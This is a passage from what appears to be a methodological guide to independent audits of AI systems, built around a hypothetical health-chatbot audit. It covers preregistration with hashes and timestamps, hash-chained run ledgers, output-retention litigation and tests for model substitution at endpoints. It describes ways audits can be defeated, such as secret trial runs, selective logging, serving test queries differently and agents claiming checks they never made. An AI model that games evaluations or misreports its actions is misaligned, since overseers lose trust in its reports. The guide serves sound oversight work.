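The argument about speeding up competitors is harder to assess. If rapid progress is dangerous, as Anthropic's leaders say, publishing research methods could do real harm. But secrecy also protects the company's lead, and Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. An outsider can't separate the two motives without seeing the material. Confidential disclosure to a body that doesn't compete with Anthropic would largely avoid the problem.

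Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that no settled method exists for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that companies seldom make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. The objection applies strongly to METR's November assessment, where the evidence was ambiguous and the public saw little of it. It applies much less to the health chatbot, whose provider has made a precise claim. The auditor can publish all 1,950 questions, answers and scores with hardly any redactions, because the helpline removed the callers' personal details beforehand.

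In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an October article for the website Just Security, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. The November reviews suggest that it creates some. METR publicly disagreed with the company about its warning threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing.

Anthropic decides whom to admit, and it pays at least one of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. METR says that AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access and free use of their models.

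A company can also decline to take part. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. By December, White was describing the institute as a partner whose work with Anthropic would continue. Unless a law gives the evaluator a right of access, the provider can grant access and later withdraw it. This is less of a risk for the health chatbot's auditor, because anyone can visit the website.

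## Registering the protocol so that it cannot be changed unseen

The health chatbot's auditor now has a protocol and a signed agreement, and can register the protocol. Registration should let a reader who doesn't trust the auditor check that the protocol existed by a certain date and that nobody has altered it since. It should also keep the questions hidden from the provider until the audit is over.

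### What a registry records

The Open Science Framework (OSF), which the 2020 election researchers used, keeps a frozen copy of whatever researchers register. According to its help page *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, nobody can edit or delete this copy, but researchers can keep it private for up to four years (an "embargo"). They can also withdraw it, in which case OSF removes the form and files but, as *Withdraw a Registration* explains, still shows the title, the contributors and a justification. Researchers can update the answers they typed into the form, but *Registration Files* notes that they cannot replace the files they attached, so the protocol belongs in an attached file.

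AsPredicted turns the answers to nine questions into a short, dated PDF with its own web address. ZBW, a German economics library, points out in its guide *AsPredicted* that the service has no searchable directory of all registrations. Readers can check the registration an auditor cites, but they cannot look for others the auditor left out. Zenodo, a general repository for research files, accepts updated files, so readers have to check which version carries the early date.

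### Hashes and timestamps

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The common method SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor can therefore publish the hash now and the file later, and readers can check that the two match.

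*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that a matching hash does not show when the auditor wrote the file. Its researchers hashed one of their plans after reading some of the data, so they don't describe that test as pre-registered. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on a model that writes database queries, the developers hashed every registration but kept the files in their own repository, so the only dates are their own. By those dates, one registration preceded its result by three minutes, and another entered the repository together with its results. The developers disclose this and plan to use an outside registry.

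An independent timestamp can date the hash. Under the RFC 3161 standard, a timestamp authority signs the hash together with the current time, and anyone can check the signature later. OpenTimestamps, a free service, anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, which no single organization controls. Both methods prove that the file existed by a certain time, but not when a model wrote the answers, a limit that *TimeMark* (2026) describes for AI-generated text in general. An auditor could collect 1,950 answers, write a plan that suits them, then timestamp the plan first and the answers later.

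The protocol's lottery draw helps show what happened after registration, because nobody could know its result beforehand. Signed random numbers, which the US standards institute NIST publishes every minute, can serve the same purpose. Panossian (2026) used them in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, a study of how a text's layout affects the programs that language models write from it. Panossian timestamped the complete plan at 17:33 UTC on 7 August 2026. The plan named a NIST number due at 19:28, and a hash of the plan and that number together determined which texts got which layout. Readers can check both times and repeat the calculation without Panossian's help.

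Random numbers offer less protection if they exist before the registration. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of conflicts between Chinese laws, derived its random seeds from the hash of an earlier registration. Readers can reproduce those seeds, but the researchers could have calculated them and tried them out before registering the new study.

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
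|---|---|---|
| Deposit in a registry | The protocol existed by this date | Whether the auditor registered other protocols, or already had the answers |
| Hash | The file published later is the one the auditor hashed | When the auditor wrote it, and whether it was the only one |
| Independent timestamp | The hash existed by this time | When the model gave its answers |
| Later public random number | Nobody could know at registration which questions would come up | Whether the auditor had already tried every question on the list |

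### Publishing the rules but not the questions

Publishing the whole protocol lets the provider look up the questions and prepare for them, but if the auditor hides everything, the public cannot tell that an audit has begun and won't notice if a failed one is never reported.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a way to run competitions between language models, based on school olympiads. The organizers publish the rules, budgets and scoring methods in advance, along with a hash of an encrypted archive of the problems. After the competition they release the problems, so that anyone can use the hash to check that the organizers didn't change them. Cruz and Aji had not yet tried this. They would also give less weight to results from models that stay on a company's own servers, because the company could change the model or route the questions elsewhere.

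A plain hash can reveal the contents of a file if someone can guess them. Suppose the chatbot's provider already had the helpline's questions, perhaps because the helpline had shared them with other researchers, and wanted to know the week of the audit. It could write a version of the sealed file for each week of the year, hash all 52, and see which one matched the auditor's hash. To prevent this, the auditor adds a long random string to the file before hashing it. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking how a company trained a customer's model, uses 256 random bits for each record, which is far too many to guess.

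The health chatbot's auditor registers as follows:

1. The auditor puts the 6,000 numbered questions, the name of the helpline, the dates of the audit and a 256-bit random string in one file, and calculates its hash. The helpline keeps its own copy of the questions, so that it can later confirm where they came from.
2. The auditor publishes the rest of the protocol on OSF, with the final sample size and pass rule. The hash of the sealed file and the agreement with the provider go in the same deposit. The auditor also gets an independent timestamp for the deposited files.
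3. After the next national lottery draw, the auditor combines the winning numbers with the number of each question, hashes each combination, and sorts the questions by the results. The provider can do the same calculation. It may learn that question 4,112 comes first, but not what that question asks.
4. The auditor puts the questions to the chatbot in this order on the sealed dates.
5. After scoring, the auditor publishes the sealed file, including the random string. Readers check its hash, repeat the sorting, and confirm that the auditor asked the questions in the right order and skipped none.

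The helpline's copy matters because the hash shows only that the auditor kept to one list, not that the list was fair.

An embargo would be simpler. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) registered its protocol on OSF in two parts, one before its pilot and one after, and kept both private until the paper appeared. Its software would collect or analyze data only if it was running from the registered version of the code. But an embargo would do little for the chatbot's auditor, because the provider already knows from the agreement that an audit is coming. It suits an auditor testing without the provider's knowledge, if the embargo has a fixed end.

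### A registered audit of AI coding assistants

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) describes an audit that followed most of these steps. Programmers increasingly let AI assistants install software, and attackers exploit this with fake or hijacked packages. Software projects can publish evidence of where their files come from, such as digital signatures, signed build records, and lists of components. Shan wanted to know whether the assistants look at this evidence before installing.

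Shan deposited the protocol on Zenodo on 22 August 2026 and ran the first trial on 30 August. The deposit was closed to the public until the paper appeared, but it had a date, a permanent identifier and a list of file hashes. Before assembling the deposit, a program compared the protocol's text with the settings, the experimental conditions in the code and the results of the project draw, and would have stopped if any of them disagreed. This check guards against a common accident, in which the registered text doesn't match the study that the code runs.

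The audit used six research software projects from a collection of 87. Shan removed those that could not be installed or had served as examples in an earlier paper, put the rest in a random order fixed by a recorded seed, and took the first three suitable projects from each of two fields. Readers can repeat the draw, but because Shan made it before the deposit, they can't tell whether it was the only one. Taking the seed from a public random number generated after the deposit would have settled that.

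Each project came in nine versions. One was unmodified, seven contained evidence that was either genuine or signed by the wrong party, and one reproduced contradictions in the project's own documentation. Three models worked on every version, both with and without an approval step, for a total of 1,920 trials. Shan scored the assistants' actions from the computer's logs and ignored their own accounts.

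Shan logged one deviation. The model registered for the trials on Shan's own computer, gpt-oss:20b, produced nothing usable in four pilot trials, so Shan replaced it with the next candidate on a registered list before the main trials. The registered spending limit of $100 also stopped a smaller set of extra trials with 22 still to run, all on the most expensive model. Shan reported those 22 as missing.

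The assistants opened a piece of evidence before deciding whether to install in only 9 of the 1,920 trials, and they never ran a command to check it. The registered test compared 8 such trials out of 1,344 with evidence present against none out of 384 without. It showed no sign that the presence of evidence made a difference (p = 0.50). The test could hardly have detected a difference with so few cases, so the low overall rate is the stronger finding.

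Shan registered a main test and a substitute in case the main one could not be calculated, but wrote down exactly when to switch only after the deposit, a detail missing from the deviations log. Shan did this before running the analysis, but it is unclear from the paper whether the results were already visible. The timing probably did not affect the conclusion. Trials with evidence made up 78% of the trials compared, so even if evidence made no difference, all eight cases would fall among them about 13% of the time.

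### Late registrations and multiple registrations

Some registrations come late for understandable reasons. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) used one set of decision rules that was drafted while the experiment was already running, but before the researchers had read any answers. Rules drafted at that point cannot be fitted to the results. The registry's date cannot confirm that nobody had looked, however, so the report should give the order of events and let readers judge.

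Multiple registrations are harder to detect. An auditor could register ten sealed lists, run an audit on each, and open only the one with the most favorable result. That list's hash, timestamp and lottery draw would all be valid.

Panossian's study shows how a researcher can be open about repeated registrations. The plan with the 7 August timestamp was the fourth. Panossian abandoned the first after a software error and the second because the computer went to sleep shortly before the random number appeared. The third was abandoned after the models had answered all 320 requests, because a check found that the next program could not run. Panossian wrote and timestamped a record of each failure before starting again, and reports that nobody had calculated any results. But Panossian concedes that lessons from the failed attempts could have influenced the final design.

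Registries offer some protection against less open people. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates and that OSF registrations become public when their embargoes end. Neither measure catches an auditor who spreads registrations over several services, or who only timestamps hashes, from which no one can tell what the files contain. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* sets out a protocol for AI research agents in which an independent authority would record every audit before it starts, so that a missing audit would leave a gap in the record. No such authority took part in the paper's own trials, which its researchers ran and checked themselves.

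The chatbot's auditor can get part of this benefit by naming the OSF registration in its agreement with the provider as the only valid one for this audit. The auditor then cannot substitute another list. But if the auditor and the provider colluded, they could sign ten agreements, each naming a different registration.

### Running the test first and registering afterwards

Registering a clinical trial before the first patient enrolls is strong evidence that the results do not exist yet, because producing them takes months and many people. Registration is weaker evidence for an audit of a language model in public use, because anyone can question the model and get answers at once. In Panossian's abandoned third attempt, collecting the answers to all 320 requests took 501 seconds. A researcher could run such a study, adjust it until the result looked right, and register it the same day.

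No registry can rule out undisclosed requests. Panossian says that the study's elaborate records cannot prove there were none, partly because providers do not sign their responses in a way that outsiders can check. Shan compared the study's cost records with the providers' bills. Anthropic's bill was $87.56 against a recorded $87.40, OpenAI's was 10% higher than the records, and Google's was 13% lower. A second full run on the same accounts would probably have shown up in the bills. They would not show a run on another account or extra trials on Shan's own computer, where there was no charge per trial.

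Thomas and colleagues propose restoring the conditions of a clinical trial by registering the analysis before the model it will test exists. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register it with a precise rule for which future models qualify. They run the registered analysis on the first qualifying model to be released. They can try as many prompts and settings as they like on current models, because a combination that produces the desired result on one model often fails on the next.

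Thomas and colleagues measured how often this happens using two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether an AI had written each of the 100 peer reviews described earlier, none of which were AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two days had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a researcher who reported that people ate less on the second day would be wrong. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as manipulated if it resulted in at least 3% of the reviews being labeled AI-written, or in the second day being chosen at least 53% of the time.

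In 23 cases among the reviews, a combination produced a false result on one model and the team could test it on the next. It failed on the next model in 17 of them (73.9%). For the diaries, it failed in 32 of 44 cases (72.7%). The team also followed its own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven manipulated combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok.

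Many of the manipulated combinations behind the diary figure were probably lucky results that did not repeat. A model that chose between the days by tossing a coin would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and 27% of the manipulated combinations carried over. Preventing researchers from publishing lucky results is still useful, but the experiment provides less evidence about prompts that push every model in the same direction.

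The method appeared to have few drawbacks. When the team added real differences to the diary data, a test of the next model detected them about as often as a second test of the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10 days for the next model. Waiting without registering would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one combination.

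### Can this work for a chatbot already in use?

Thomas and colleagues designed their method for researchers who use models as tools and can switch to another, but the health chatbot's auditor has to test a particular product. If the auditor waited for the next model, the result would describe the new version, and people using the current one would learn nothing about it.

The method also offers less protection when a single company supplies all the models. In the experiment, at least half of the manipulated combinations still failed on the next model from the same company, but the numbers were small. The provider decides when to release an update and has it first, so a provider that audits itself can test the new version privately, register, and then release it. Registering for the next version is therefore most useful for repeated audits by outsiders. After this audit, for example, the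 auditor could register a second one for the first major update, as long as the provider has to announce updates.

For a system already in use, the auditor can register the protocol before the questions exist. The list could consist of dose questions that callers ask the helpline after the registration date, so nobody could have tried them on the system in advance. But if the helpline receives about 6,000 such questions a year, collecting 1,950 would take about four months.

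The chatbot's auditor decides to keep last year's questions because a secret trial run would be of limited use. The provider's claim sets the 1% limit, the error rates chosen earlier determine the pass rule, and the lottery picks the questions. However, an auditor who had secretly tried all 6,000 questions would know roughly how the audit would end, and could still adjust the definition of an unsafe answer to influence the result or decide not to hold the audit.

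As a further check, the provider can search its older logs for the questions on the sealed list once the auditor has opened it. If hundreds of them turn up in the weeks before registration, the auditor should explain why. The search would miss reworded questions. A provider that had just passed would have little reason to run a search, so the agreement should require one whatever the verdict.

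## Recording and keeping every output

Once the protocol is registered, the auditor can start questioning the health chatbot. The auditor records each question and whatever the chatbot returns in the run ledger. Readers will later recompute the published rate from this ledger, so a missing entry can distort the result as much as a wrong score.

### The attempt as the unit

An attempt is one request sent to the chatbot. The ledger needs an entry for every attempt, whether it ends in an answer, a refusal, an error message or no response. Each retry is a new attempt, and pilot and abandoned runs belong in the ledger too.

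An auditor who logged only successful answers could dismiss an unwelcome one as a technical fault and ask again. Even an honest auditor would lose information by omitting failed attempts. If the chatbot's safety filter cut the connection whenever someone mentioned an overdose, the auditor would need a log of every attempt to see that timeouts were concentrated on those questions.

Suppose the chatbot answers 1,909 questions on the first attempt and 41 on the second, and returns no text for three more questions after three attempts each. The audit then has 1,950 answers and the ledger lists 2,000 attempts (1,909 + 82 + 9), so a reader can reconcile the two totals. Zhu and Zhang published this kind of account for their 52,988 attempts. Of these, 52,574 received a response, 413 failed in transmission, and one had no recorded outcome. Their program counts each attempt before sending it, so the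 total includes attempts that are cut short.

Kong and Cao (2026), in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, applied a stricter rule when they tested whether two small models could rate how much repetition web pages contain. They kept every scheduled answer in the total, counted unreadable ones as wrong and never retried. Neither model met their standard, so they withheld the ratings but kept the raw responses. They later found that their check had overlooked one of its requirements, that each answer cite two to four pieces of evidence. Because they had kept the responses, they could apply this requirement without running the models again.

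Abandoned runs are the easiest to leave out of the record, because they often fail for dull reasons. Zhu and Zhang list eleven exclusions and keep the data and costs of each. In one, a faulty setup produced 1,817 attempts that the provider rejected. In another, two copies of their program ran at once, so a batch planned for 100 requests received 285, and 21 of the test items got conflicting answers. Choosing between those answers afterwards would have been selective reporting, so Zhu and Zhang excluded the whole day's results and repeated the day under a new label.

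An audit of an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, needs a longer record. The ledger must include every tool call with its inputs and result, and the state of the environment (such as files, web pages and accounts) before and after the task. An agent may report that it checked a medicine's leaflet without having opened it. Even if it did, a reader needs the version it opened, because the page may have changed since.

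### The run ledger, entry by entry

Zhu and Zhang's programs write to an append-only log. For each attempt, they add one record just before sending the request and another after the response arrives or the attempt fails. The table adapts the fields in these records to the health chatbot.

| Field | What the auditor records | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Planned slot | The question's place in the lottery order | Skipped or repeated questions |
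| Retry count | First, second or third attempt | Retries that the protocol does not allow |
| Full request | The question and everything else the browser sent | Added wording or changed settings |
| Raw response | The unedited data that arrived, and a screenshot | Edited answers, or answers cut off on the user's screen |
| Times | Universal time, before sending and after the response | Unexplained gaps, and mismatches with the provider's log |
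| Provider metadata | Any model name, version label, error code, length count or reason for stopping | Visible changes to the system |
| Hashes | Hashes of the request, the response and the previous record | Later changes to the ledger |

An audit has to record each request exactly as it was sent. In one of Zhu and Zhang's runs, the setting that should have turned off the model's extended reasoning never reached the provider, and all 100 responses hit the length limit and were unusable. The hash of each request could not reveal the fault because it covered the settings the researchers gave their software, not the data the software sent. Zhu and Zhang's full specification therefore includes a hash of the request as sent.

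Readers can't tell from a blank field why it is empty, so Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, use four codes instead of blanks. MISSING means the team should have collected the item but didn't, NA means it does not apply, PENDING means it is still in progress, and INVALID means it failed a check. Nobody may replace a code with a zero, and the report must state how many entries have codes. For example, the auditor enters NA for the version label if the chatbot's website doesn't show one, and MISSING if it does but the auditor forgot to save it.

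An audit also needs a rule for resuming after an interruption. Zhu and Zhang allow a program to resume only if the existing log exactly matches the start of the registered plan. After a computer crash, the health chatbot's auditor can apply the same check and continue from the first unfinished slot. When the run ends, the auditor lists every file with its hash and stops writing to the files.

### How chained hashes expose changes

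A separate hash for each record would not reveal that a record had disappeared. The auditor therefore links them in a chain:

h(i) = H( h(i−1) ‖ H(record i) )

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two strings. Each link h(i) depends on the current record and the previous link, so it also depends on every earlier record. The first link, h(0), can be the hash of the registered protocol, which ties the ledger to this audit. If someone later changes record 700, link 700 no longer matches, and neither does any link after it. Deleting or reordering records also breaks the chain.

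An auditor who controls the entire ledger can change record 700 and recalculate all the later links in less than a second. The auditor could also cut off the last 50 records, leaving a shorter chain with no visible fault. To prevent both, the auditor has to deposit the latest link and the number of records with an outsider, such as a timestamp authority. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that readers still have to trust a log's operator if that operator also runs the system that protects the log.

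Zhou and Yu describe how the last record in a chain can be changed without detection. In August 2026 they were trying to freeze the protocol and records for a study of their own research methods. In one version, the last record was a successful attempt, and both of their audits still passed after a single byte of it was changed. A chain protects each record through the links that follow it, but nothing followed or otherwise anchored this one. They added a checkpoint written by software, a permanent label marking the end of the chain, and a test that changes the same byte to confirm that the audits now fail.

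The label was an annotated tag in the version-control system Git, which records when the tag was created. Whoever controls the repository can replace the tag, so it protects well against accidents but less well against a dishonest owner. The health chatbot's auditor therefore sends the latest link to a timestamp authority every hour and to the pharmacists' helpline every evening. At 390 questions a day, sending it only once a day would leave up to 390 answers open to undetected changes. With questions spread over 13 hours, hourly timestamps reduce this to about 30.

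A hash tree (or Merkle tree) lets the auditor reveal one record without the others. The auditor hashes the records in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, until a single hash remains. Anyone with that final hash can check that a record belongs to the tree by using one neighboring hash from each level. For 4,000 records (two for each of 2,000 attempts), the check takes 12 neighboring hashes, because 2^12 is 4,096. If the provider disputes one answer, the auditor can prove that it was in the ledger all along. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure.

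### Draws that never reached the ledger

Hashing cannot reveal an answer that the auditor never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains, hash trees and a blockchain to protect the records of AI agents, but it explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but cannot ensure that every event reaches it. An auditor could ask each question twice in private, log only the better answer, and still have a valid hash chain.

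The lottery fixed the order of the questions, so a reader can first check the log against the planned slots to see if question 212 is missing or out of place. But this check cannot detect a second, unlogged draw of question 212.

The provider's request count can reveal replaced answers, but only if it is accurate to about 1%. Replacing 27 answers is enough for a chatbot with a 2% unsafe rate to pass, and this adds about 27 requests to 2,000. Bills may be too imprecise, as in Shan's audit, where two of the three bills differed from the study's records by 10% or more. The health chatbot's website is free, so the auditor has no bill and relies on the request log that the provider has agreed to supply.

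An auditor could still use a connection that the agreement doesn't list, and the provider would then have to search all its traffic for the questions.

A logging relay is stronger because it does not rely on either side. A third party, such as a university, runs the browser used to question the chatbot and records the answers in its own ledger. Only answers in that ledger count towards the result. The third party has to run the browser itself because connections to websites are normally encrypted, so a relay that only passed data along could not read the answers.

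The auditor could still question the chatbot privately, but would gain much less from doing so. Suppose question 212 gets an unsafe answer half the time. A private test might reveal this, but the answer sent through the relay would be generated anew, with the same 50% chance of being unsafe. The auditor could not substitute the private answer or skip the question, and an abandoned run would remain in the relay's ledger. Readers would still have to trust the relay's operator not to collude with the auditor, and the provider might learn to recognize the relay's connection.

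### Storage, privacy and secrets

Text is cheap to store. Zhu and Zhang's archive for their second campaign holds 45,586 attempts in 66 megabytes, or about 1.5 kilobytes each, though their model's replies were short. At 20 kilobytes per attempt, the health chatbot's 2,000 attempts would still need only 40 megabytes. Adding a half-megabyte screenshot of each would take another gigabyte.

Records of agents can be much larger. If an auditor saves a 2-gigabyte copy of the environment after each of 1,000 trials, the total is 2 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, five years of storage would cost about $2,400. Saving one starting copy and only the changes from each trial would cut the cost considerably.

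Personal data is a greater concern. The helpline removed its callers' details, but the ledger also contains the addresses of the auditor's connections and perhaps login codes. Zhu and Zhang's software drops anything resembling a password or key from the provider's response headers before saving them. This is a sensible exception to full retention if the auditor says which fields it affects.

If a law requires the auditor to delete a record, the auditor deletes the text, keeps the hash and notes the deletion. The chain can stay intact because each link uses only the record's hash. Like the sealed question file, each record needs its own random string, which the auditor deletes along with the text, so that nobody can recover a short answer, such as a standard refusal, by guessing. Zhou and Yu guard against the same kind of guessing by omitting even the hash of their software's list of sensitive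 words from their public records.

Other records are risky to publish because of what they contain. A red-teaming transcript may include a working method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model, and a chatbot's output may include the provider's confidential system prompt. These are reasons to limit who can read the records, but deleting them would prevent anyone from checking the audit.

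### The order to keep ChatGPT's outputs

Retention can conflict with privacy when the outputs come from ordinary users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organizations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some conversations, partly because users had asked it to.

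In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything and instead asked whether it could separate or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, then required it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

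District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. A broad duty to keep records can lead people to avoid creating them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reported that organizations were responding to the order by seeking contracts under which a provider stores no prompts or answers.

The order was in force for about four and a half months before the two sides agreed to end it. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, most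 of them news sites.

By then the parties were also arguing over older conversations. OpenAI had offered the news organizations 20 million anonymized conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) then proposed to provide only the potentially relevant ones, which it would find by searching for sequences of words shared with the plaintiffs' articles, among other methods.

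OpenAI's privacy concern was reasonable, since the sample contained conversations of people unconnected to the case. But its proposal would have let one side decide which outputs the other could see. A search for shared word sequences finds copied passages but can miss a close paraphrase. Wang ordered the company to produce the entire sample. Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reported, and found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the evidence.

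Even the full sample could include only conversations that still existed when OpenAI drew it. If people who used ChatGPT to get around newspapers' paywalls deleted their conversations more often than other users did, the sample would understate how common this use was.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. This is a strong argument for retention, because nobody can find out how ChatGPT behaved without the filter by testing the filtered version.

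In July, the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson calling the allegations "blatantly false". In August, OpenAI told the court that the request misrepresented routine legal practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

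The health chatbot's audit creates much less of a conflict. Its agreement requires the provider to keep only the auditor's own queries for five years (some laws set other periods), so it doesn't cover users' conversations. This fits the principle of data minimization, which Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* as not keeping data longer than necessary. But data minimization also weakens another of the audit's safeguards, the provider's search of its older logs for secret trial runs, because the provider may have deleted those logs.

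### Who can read the ledger

An auditor who keeps everything does not have to publish everything.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Every answer, score and count | Nobody can take back personal data or dangerous text |
| Controlled access | Approved readers can check everything, and the public relies on them | Whoever grants access can turn critics away |
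| Escrow with published hashes | That a file, once opened, is the one the auditor deposited | Until an agreed event opens the file, nobody checks its contents |

Zhu and Zhang release their plans, processed data, costs and lists of files to everyone, and offer the providers' raw responses on request, subject to a review of the providers' terms. They also publish the hash of every restricted file, so a researcher who later receives one can tell whether it has changed. Readers without the raw responses cannot check that the processed data match them. Zhu and Zhang hold the restricted files themselves, so the hashes would not help if they lost the files or refused to share them. In an escrow arrangement, an independent holder keeps the files and releases them under conditions fixed in advance, such as a formal challenge to the result.

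The health chatbot's auditor publishes all the questions, answers, scores and failed attempts. The connection addresses and full browser data go to a university library, which will release them to a court or to anyone the auditor and the provider both accept. The auditor publishes the hashes of these files the same day as the report. For a red-teaming exercise, the transcripts would also go into escrow, and the public would see only the number of attempts and a description of each failure.

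## Establishing which system answered the queries

The health chatbot's run ledger shows what the website returned, but not which model wrote it. Endpoints often send a model name with each answer, but the provider controls that field and can enter any name. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the name as a claim. An attestation, by contrast, would be cryptographic evidence of what software a machine is running.

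Asking a model to identify itself doesn't reliably establish which system answered. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. When Tian added a system prompt of the kind a reseller might use, every substitute model gave the name of the model it was replacing.

Resellers pass customers' queries on to models that other companies run, and they can profit by charging for an expensive model and using a cheap one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check. Researchers designed most of the tests below for resellers, but an auditor has the same problem when a provider sets up a special endpoint for an audit.

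### How the served system can differ from the named one

| Difference | What the provider does | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Other weights | Runs an older, smaller or unrelated model | The result describes a different model |
| Reduced precision | Stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing (quantization) | Answers may change, often only slightly |
| Changed system prompt | Adds standing instructions that the auditor can't see | The same weights may give more or less careful answers |
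| Mixed pool | Spreads requests over servers with different models or settings | A small sample may miss the worst servers |
| Recognition of tests | Sends suspected test queries to the named model and other queries elsewhere | The result describes only what auditors receive |

Some of these differences result from ordinary engineering. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove from the answers which component changed or whether the provider meant to deceive anyone.

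A mix of systems answering the queries would not invalidate the audit of the health chatbot, because the public gets the same mix. Knowing which system answered matters more if the auditor uses a special endpoint, or if someone wants to apply the result to a later month.

### Comparing the endpoint with a trusted reference

The usual test has five steps:

1. Find a reference that is known to run the named system. It can be the developer's own service or, if the weights are public, a copy on the auditor's computer.
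2. Send the same queries with the same settings to the reference and to the endpoint under test.
3. Choose a statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
4. Compare the reference with itself many times, to see how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed.
5. Fix a threshold before querying the endpoint, such as the value that the reference exceeds in only 5% of comparisons with itself.

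The fourth step is necessary because even an unchanged endpoint varies, as Zhu and Zhang's repeated requests showed. Honest providers also differ in their temperature, default prompts and software. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that if a test uses only one configuration of the reference, an honest provider's change of settings looks like substitution.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by setting the threshold at the highest value that any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations requires. They run the named model themselves and calculate how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for temperature, they count the answers that remain very surprising. Across 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the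 time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests.

The choice of configurations affects the false alarm rate, which rose to 26.9% for one developer's own endpoint when Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition. The test can also miss substitutions. When the previous release of the same model wrote a quarter of the answers, one version of the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests.

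### A test that keeps every response

Wu and colleagues compared seven routes to the same open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. One was DeepSeek's own service, which also supplied the reference, and the other six ran through outside companies.

They first fixed 12 short prompts, each asking the model to pick one digit at random from a set of two to four. They also fixed the answer categories, which were the permitted digits and OTHER. Blank, missing and malformed responses counted as OTHER. The reference supplied its probability for each digit. If they expected a digit less than once in 50 answers, they merged it into OTHER before querying any of the routes.

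They then sent each prompt 50 times to each route, for a total of 600 requests per route. They deleted no response.

The first statistic, average fidelity loss, is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q_i ln(q_i / π_i)

π_i is the reference's probability for category i, and q_i is the tested route's. If the reference gives 60% to one digit, 30% to another and 10% to OTHER, while the route gives 40%, 40% and 20%, D is about 0.09. D would be zero if the two matched exactly, but with only 50 answers, chance alone produces a positive value. Wu and colleagues estimated that value by simulation and subtracted it. They then averaged the results over the 12 prompts and used 20,000 more simulated audits to estimate how often chance would produce an average that large.

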